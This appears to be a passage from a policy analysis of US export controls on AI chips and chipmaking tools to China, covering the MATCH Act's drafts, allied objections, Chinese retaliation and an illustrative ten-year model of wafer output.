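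| Controls on mature-node tools | The most help, if allies join | Help later, but could provoke a cut-off first | None for existing suppliers |

Tool controls would do the most to protect other chipmakers from Chinese competition, especially in China and other countries where American import rules don't apply. But without the Chinese factories built since 2022, buyers would probably face a worse shortage in 2026. Supporters of tool controls could reply that other companies would have built more if they had not feared Chinese prices. That is doubtful, at least for the biggest foundries, because TSMC and Samsung have pulled back from older production during a boom.

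Import and purchasing rules suit America's own dependence better than export controls do. They act on the products Americans use, and they let foreign toolmakers keep their Chinese customers. Officials can then reserve export controls for advanced chips, where allies agree more readily and China has fewer alternatives. But the existing measures are still weak, because the new tariff is set at zero and the purchase ban is a year away.

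Most of these measures would work better if buyers knew where their chips came from. Manufacturers told BIS they usually can't find out unless the chip supplier tells them. A rule that made suppliers disclose where they process and package each chip would cost far less than a new factory. With such a rule, carmakers could have seen in 2025 how much they depended on one plant in Dongguan.

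## Choosing between narrower and broader controls

If import and purchasing rules deal with America's dependence on Chinese mature chips, export controls can concentrate on China's advanced chips. That still leaves open how broad they should be. Most proposals come close to one of four designs:

- Chips only: restrict AI accelerators and rented computing power, and let Chinese factories buy any tools they want.
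- Chokepoint tools: restrict AI chips and also the few tools that China can't replace, above all lithography machines.
- All 300 mm tools: restrict AI chips and every tool for 300 mm wafers, whoever the Chinese buyer is.
- Chips sold, tools withheld: restrict tools, but let Chinese companies buy American AI chips.

The rules in force in late 2026 combine country-wide controls on the most advanced tools, wider restrictions on certain factories and companies, and licensed sales of the H200.

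### The case for each design

Hardly anyone proposes lifting every tool control, which would allow sales of EUV machines to China, but toolmakers' arguments against further controls point towards the chips-only design. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October 2026 that new limits on its sales would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). If Washington fears China's computing power, it could control chips directly and let competition from foreign machines keep Chinese toolmakers small. But with free access to tools, SMIC would eventually make the kind of accelerators that Nvidia is barred from selling to China. CXMT could also buy the foreign tools it needs to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so defenders of this design could not count on Huawei's shortage of HBM, which is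 worse than its shortage of processors, to last.

The chokepoint design has the most organised support. The main bill behind it is the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), which members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the sponsors say they want to stop sales of "chokepoint" equipment that adversaries can't build themselves. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, the former White House official Saif Khan and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, endorsed the bill in the same document. Three conservative groups, Heritage Action, the Foundation for American Innovation and American Compass, wrote to House leaders in favour of stronger controls on chips and tools.

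Bans help Chinese toolmakers most where they already have good machines to sell, so supporters of this design want to ban the tools for which China has hardly any good alternatives of its own. Dassen objects that such a ban guarantees orders to whichever Chinese company first builds a working machine. Supporters can point out that China has been unable to buy EUV machines since at least 2019 and has still built only a prototype. That is fairly good evidence that a ban doesn't quickly produce a substitute for the machines that are hardest to build. The evidence is weaker for immersion scanners, which a Chinese company has begun to mass-produce.

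Support for restricting all 300 mm tools comes mainly from people who think officials can't tell one factory from another. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which distrusts buyers' stated purposes, comes closest to supporting this. Nazak Nikakhtar, the former acting head of BIS, would also restrict mature production as a goal in itself. But restricting all 300 mm tools would give Naura and AMEC every order they could fill in etching, deposition and cleaning, where they already compete with foreign companies. To counter this, the committee would restrict the parts that Chinese toolmakers import. This would hold the toolmakers back for a time, but Chinese parts makers would then have the same captive market that the toolmakers have now.

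The Trump administration's policy since December 2025 resembles the last design, since it allows H200 sales and has left the tool controls in place. There is a reasonable case for treating chips and tools differently. An accelerator is out of date within several years and Washington can block sales of replacements, while a lithography scanner can print chips for decades. Selling chips may also keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick hoped. But every chip sold adds computing power immediately, and one million H200s would provide more than Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire output in 2026. BIS caps sales at half of a chip's American volume, which could still be a very large number for a popular chip.

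### The MATCH Act's first text

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) defines a chokepoint with a simple test. A tool is covered if no country of concern makes it "in high volume" and as well as the world's leading supplier does. The main country of concern is China. The first text also lists tools that officials would have to cover in any case:

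- all immersion scanners, however well or badly they align layers
- deposition and etching tools for through-silicon vias
- cryogenic etching tools, which work at very low temperatures and cut the deep, narrow holes in flash memory
- tools that deposit cobalt, which some advanced chips use in their wiring

The list matches China's current difficulties well, because a factory that can't make through-silicon vias can't connect the layers of an HBM stack. But it is less consistent with the test, since some of these machines may be easier to replace than a scanner. Chinese toolmakers are already fairly strong in etching and deposition.

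The controls on these tools would be country-wide, and officials would have to refuse every licence. The only general exception would be for existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as Samsung's.

A second set of restrictions, on factories, is much broader than the bill's name suggests. It would cut off nearly all foreign equipment, parts and service to any plant that makes advanced chips, and to any plant that SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei or Hua Hong owns or has ever owned. Hua Hong makes almost only mature chips. The text also covers every Chinese toolmaker and any company that has a joint venture or research agreement with one. Chipmakers and toolmakers routinely develop processes together, so this clause could have covered a large part of the Chinese industry. For these companies, the first text came close to the design that restricts all 300 mm tools.

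The bill would extend American jurisdiction to almost every modern foreign machine because of its parts. It would cover any item with more than "zero percent" American content, and any item containing a chip that was presumably made with American technology.

### What the sponsors gave up

Allied governments would first get time to adopt equivalent controls. If they missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to impose U.S. controls on their companies. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, offered a milder text for the House Foreign Affairs Committee's session on 22 April. The table compares the first version with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

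| | First text | Baumgartner's text |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days, once | 60 days, once |
| Licences for tools | Refusal | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at covered factories | Refusal | Licence needed, with no instruction to refuse |
| Huawei and Hua Hong | Named | Not named |
| SMIC, CXMT and YMTC | All their factories | Only as far as American controls already restrict them |
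| Chinese toolmakers | Covered | Covered |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

Baumgartner's text also drops the list of tools and refers to BIS's equipment categories instead. It probably still covers every immersion scanner, because it leaves out one of the technical limits in the category for less advanced machines.

A smaller change may matter more over time. The first text applied the chokepoint test as of the date of enactment. Baumgartner's text drops that date and requires officials to repeat their review every year. If Chinese companies learned to make a tool well and in volume, officials could take it off the list, and foreign suppliers could sell it again. The Chinese makers would then lose their protected market just as they became competitive. No existing control works like this, and it would partly answer Dassen's objection. The effect would depend largely on whether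 officials removed tools from the list, since the text also covers many tools whether or not they pass the test.

The House Select Committee on the CCP made its recommendations in October 2025, six months before the MATCH Act. It wanted country-wide controls instead of company-by-company restrictions, closer alignment by allies, and limits on the components that Chinese toolmakers use. The bill includes all three ideas, but it differs from the committee's recommendations on how many tools should face country-wide controls. The committee wanted to cover a much wider range than BIS now does, because so many tools work at both mature and advanced nodes. The bill's sponsors chose tools based on whether China can make them. A good etching machine from Lam Research would therefore be a clear target under the committee's approach, but might not count as a chokepoint under the bill.

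### The version in the defence bill

The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill. In July, lawmakers moved to put it into the annual defence bill together with two other measures on chips. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so a measure inside it is much more likely to pass than one on its own. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chinese government denounced the lawmakers' move.

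Support for the MATCH Act grew in the autumn with the controversy over Nvidia's Jensen Huang and smuggled chips. But Democratic senator Ruben Gallego called the act too broad and said it might be postponed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), released on 8 December, includes a version of the MATCH Act that McGuire told Reuters had been softened. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that this version would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. The bill would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and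 require companies to track them. A ban on Blackwell may leave room for selling older chips such as the H200, so even this bill could combine chokepoint controls with some chip sales.

On 9 December the bill had yet to become law, though the House could vote that week. Even passage might leave much undecided. ASML's head of geopolitical affairs, Sebastian Reyn, told Dutch members of parliament that the administration would first have to decide how to carry out the act, and that the act itself calls for consultation with partners, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML en de Match Act* (2026). An administration that wants a quiet relationship with Beijing could prolong that consultation to delay carrying out the act.

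### Servicing the machines China already has

China already owns far more immersion scanners than it needs to make its AI chips, and a ban on new sales does not affect those machines. The servicing clause could therefore reduce China's output much sooner than the sales ban.

American toolmakers already can't service China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that both companies keep full-time staff at customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without this help.

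ChinaTalk itself is more skeptical. Most of the engineers are Chinese, and ASML and Tokyo Electron hire them locally or use subcontractors. If the foreign companies left, the engineers would stay and could do the same work directly for the factory at a higher salary. But for some repairs ASML sends specialists from the Netherlands, who would be harder to replace.

Parts are a bigger problem. An immersion scanner occasionally needs a new laser, which comes from either Cymer, which ASML owns, or Gigaphoton of Japan. The bill doesn't make clear whether those suppliers could keep delivering if ASML had to stop. RSLaser, a Beijing company, might offer a substitute, and unauthorised dealers already sell many other parts.

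A factory can also repair one machine with parts from another, so Beijing could keep the advanced lines running by leaving some mature lines short of parts. But the advanced lines would need the best maintenance, because they tolerate less alignment error. A servicing ban would therefore probably lower yields at SMIC before it stopped any machines, and outsiders would find it hard to measure the effect.

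Under the first text, the ban applied to chokepoint tools anywhere in China, so it would also have covered scanners in ordinary mature-chip factories. With mature chips in short supply worldwide, this would also have hurt carmakers and appliance makers in other countries.

### Dutch objections

The Dutch government's first complaint is that each country should set its own export rules, as it did in 2023 when it restricted some of ASML's immersion scanners. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that a foreign ministry spokesperson called measures with effect outside American territory "unacceptable between partners". In November, Stanciuc's article still gave the deadline for allies as 150 days, so the longer period in Baumgartner's text may not have lasted.

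Objections multiplied as the vote approached. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen repeated the argument about national decisions during a visit to Beijing on 25 November. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article in the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on controls together. Dutch members of parliament wrote to Congress that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma planned talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December.

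The second complaint is about money. JPMorgan estimates that the act would cut ASML's revenue by 10% and its earnings per share by about 12% (Pascoe, 2026, *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*). ASML expects to earn about a fifth of its 2026 revenue in China, so the bank apparently expects it to lose about half of its business there. In the bank's worst case, ASML would lose up to half its revenue from servicing immersion machines in China, and Chinese demand for its less advanced equipment would fall by a third. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that as much as $9 billion of sales is at risk.

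Jetten also gave a strategic reason. ASML's machines are one of the few technologies for which both the United States and China depend on Europe, and the Dutch government wants to keep that position. If Washington decides who may buy the machines, Europe loses much of its bargaining power to the United States.

Supporters of the bill answer that the United States has tried persuasion long enough. American officials have negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan since the Biden administration, and American toolmakers have lost business that ASML and Tokyo Electron could still take. Sales data collected by the House Select Committee on the CCP support this. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's CSET calls it "a prudent strategy" to approach partners first and impose controls on them only afterwards. The Dutch could fairly reply that a negotiation with a deadline and a threat differs from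 a request.

### The Soviet pipeline, 1982

Washington has tried to overrule its allies' export decisions before. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan restricted exports of American equipment for a pipeline to carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. In June 1982, having hardly consulted the allies, he extended the restrictions to the European subsidiaries of American companies and to European companies that used American technology under licence. Several European governments ordered their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions in November.

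ChinaTalk argues that the MATCH Act differs from the pipeline case in important ways. European leaders thought the pipeline was vital because it would make them less dependent on OPEC oil, whereas tool sales to China matter mostly to particular companies. The MATCH Act would also follow years of talks. And the Dutch and Japanese governments have already accepted some American claims of authority over foreign-made tools, at least to prevent smuggling.

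The United States also has more leverage than in 1982, because officials could forbid the use of particular American parts in machines for China. But a threat to impose the most drastic penalty, cutting ASML off from American technology altogether, is hard to believe, because TSMC and Intel can't make their best chips without ASML's EUV machines. The United States would be damaging its own supply of AI chips.

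The precedent is most worrying for enforcement. Dutch officials inspect what leaves ASML's factories, and they know the company far better than BIS does. If the Dutch government ordered ASML to keep its contracts, as governments ordered their companies to do in 1982, ASML would have to break either Dutch or American law. Even without such an order, a resentful government could enforce the rules slowly, and Washington would have trouble proving it.

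### Rare earths

China refines about nine tenths of the world's rare earths, metals that go into strong magnets, lasers and motors. It has used its hold on these and other metals several times:

- In December 2024, a day after BIS announced its controls on HBM and more tools, Beijing banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States.
- In April 2025 it began to require licences for seven rare earths. This was a reply to President Trump's tariffs, not to chip controls, but the shortage that followed helped to bring about the reversal on the H20 that summer.
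- On 9 October 2025, nine days after BIS published its affiliates rule, Beijing announced controls on five more rare earths. It also claimed authority over some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material, which resembled the American foreign direct product rule. It planned case-by-case review for uses in advanced chips.

Both governments suspended their autumn measures that November, which soon put one of the broadest controls BIS had ever written on hold. The October 2022 rule drew no comparable response and is still in force. These cases are too few to show that Beijing tolerates narrow controls and punishes broad ones, and by 2025 the two countries were also fighting over tariffs. China had also learned how effective restricting metal exports could be, so a narrow rule might now draw a strong reaction that it would not have drawn in 2022.

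A control that Washington drops under pressure can be worse than none, because it frightens Chinese buyers without denying them anything. This is a reason to impose controls by law rather than by regulation, since the president can't trade away a law in a negotiation. ChinaTalk adds that blaming Congress may spare the administration some of Beijing's anger, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying he finds it useful to refer Chinese negotiators to "the Hill". But Beijing may not care which branch is responsible, and it could also punish the Netherlands or Japan, whose companies would be refusing to deliver.

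### The designs side by side

| | Chips only | Chokepoint tools | All 300 mm tools | Chips sold, tools withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power denied | Much at first, less as Chinese factories re-equip | Much, and for longer | Only a little more than with chokepoint tools | Little while sales continue |
| Speed of Chinese substitution | Slow for tools, fast for AI chips | Faster in lithography, but from almost nothing | Fastest, above all in etching and deposition | Slower for AI chips if Beijing lets companies import |
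| Suppliers' revenue | Nvidia loses sales, toolmakers keep theirs | ASML might lose about 10% | Toolmakers lose most of their Chinese sales | Nvidia gains, toolmakers lose |
| Allied consent | Easy | Given for EUV, disputed for immersion scanners and service | Very unlikely | Hard to ask for while Nvidia sells |
| Exposure to retaliation | Low | Moderate | High | Moderate, since Beijing also gets chips |

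Extending controls from chokepoint tools to all 300 mm tools adds a great deal of cost but does little more to restrict China's advanced chipmaking, because most of the extra tools would have gone to mature factories. The broader controls make sense if limiting China's mature chip production is itself a goal. But the Japanese and Dutch governments would have to agree to give up most of their toolmakers' sales to China.

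The last design creates its own problem with allies. The US would be asking the Dutch to give up sales to China for security reasons while an American company sold AI chips there and the US Treasury took 25% of the proceeds. A Dutch minister would find that very hard to defend in parliament.

If the aim is to deny China computing power, chokepoint controls are the best option by most measures, but only if allies cooperate. A list of chipmaking tools that the Dutch and Japanese governments enforce willingly would probably achieve more than a longer one they resist.

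### Two ten-year paths

The discussion so far ignores how the effects of controls change over time. Cutting off tools reduces China's output of advanced chips at first but may raise it later, once Chinese toolmakers have grown by filling the orders that foreign companies lost. The example below illustrates this trade-off. Its numbers are invented, though the first-year figure is close to SemiAnalysis's estimate of 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, or about 0.7 million a year.

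If foreign companies keep selling tools, output in the example grows by 0.2 million wafers each year. If the United States and its allies cut off both tools and service, output falls at first and then recovers as domestic tools arrive. By the seventh year, output is growing by 0.5 million wafers a year because Chinese toolmakers have become much larger. The last column shows the results if the recovery comes one year sooner.

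| Millions of advanced wafers | Foreign tools still sold | Tools cut off | Tools cut off, faster recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Year 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Year 3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Year 4 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Year 5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Year 6 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Year 7 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Year 8 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Year 9 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Year 10 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
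| Total after 3 years | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Total after 5 years | 5.5 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Total after 10 years | 16.0 | 15.3 | 18.7 |

The cut-off reduces China's cumulative output of advanced wafers by about 40% after three years and after five. After ten years the reduction is only 4%, and China is by then making far more wafers each year than it would have made with foreign tools. If both paths continued at the same pace, China's total under the cut-off would overtake its total with foreign tools in year 11. With the faster recovery, this happens in year 8. Changing the assumptions by one year therefore reverses the result at ten years, but not at three or five.

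The ranking changes only on the strong assumption that domestic tools eventually let output grow faster than foreign tools would have. The French cotton-spinning industry that developed behind Napoleon's blockade kept its market but stayed less productive than Britain's. If Chinese output recovered but grew by only 0.2 million wafers a year, as it would have with foreign tools, it would never catch up with the output those tools would have allowed. On the other hand, a cut-off might speed up the development of a Chinese EUV machine, and then each wafer would yield better chips as well.

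The example may also exaggerate the early benefit. It assumes that the cut-off comes as a surprise, but Chinese companies have known about the MATCH Act since April 2026, and its deadlines would give them several more months to buy machines and spare parts. Both April texts mention the danger of stockpiling. Every scanner that arrives before the deadline weakens the cut-off in its first few years, which are the main reason for having it.

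### When the early years count most

Someone who expects AI to change the balance of power within a few years has good reason to care more about the top of this table than the bottom. AI systems are beginning to do some AI research. If that continues, a country with more computing power in 2028 can use it to develop better systems, which can speed up the next round of research. A lead at the right moment could then grow without further help from export controls, and chips that China made in 2035 would arrive after the important events.

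Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the contest ends, and chips made after that don't count. A wafer made in the second year then counts for 0.9 of a wafer, one made in the third year for 0.81, and so on.

| Chance each year that the contest ends | Foreign tools still sold | Tools cut off, faster recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 18.7 |
| 10% | 9.3 | 10.0 |
| 25% | 4.5 | 4.1 |

These are ten-year totals in millions of weighted wafers. In the faster case, the cut-off still leaves China with more at 10% a year, but with less at 25%. Two people who agree on every fact about Chinese toolmakers could still disagree about the MATCH Act if one expects decisive AI progress by 2030 and the other doesn't.

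It is unclear whether progress will be decisive in this sense, since the American lead in computing power has so far produced only a small lead in AI models. Someone who expects a long contest would also worry more about relations with allies and ASML's research budget, since both take years to rebuild.

Anyone who wants to cut off China's access to chipmaking tools because the next few years are critical will find it hard to also support the current policy of selling H200s, which would add a million accelerators to China's supply in those years. Restricting tools while selling chips makes more sense for someone who expects a long contest, because the chips will soon be obsolete but the tools will stay useful for longer.
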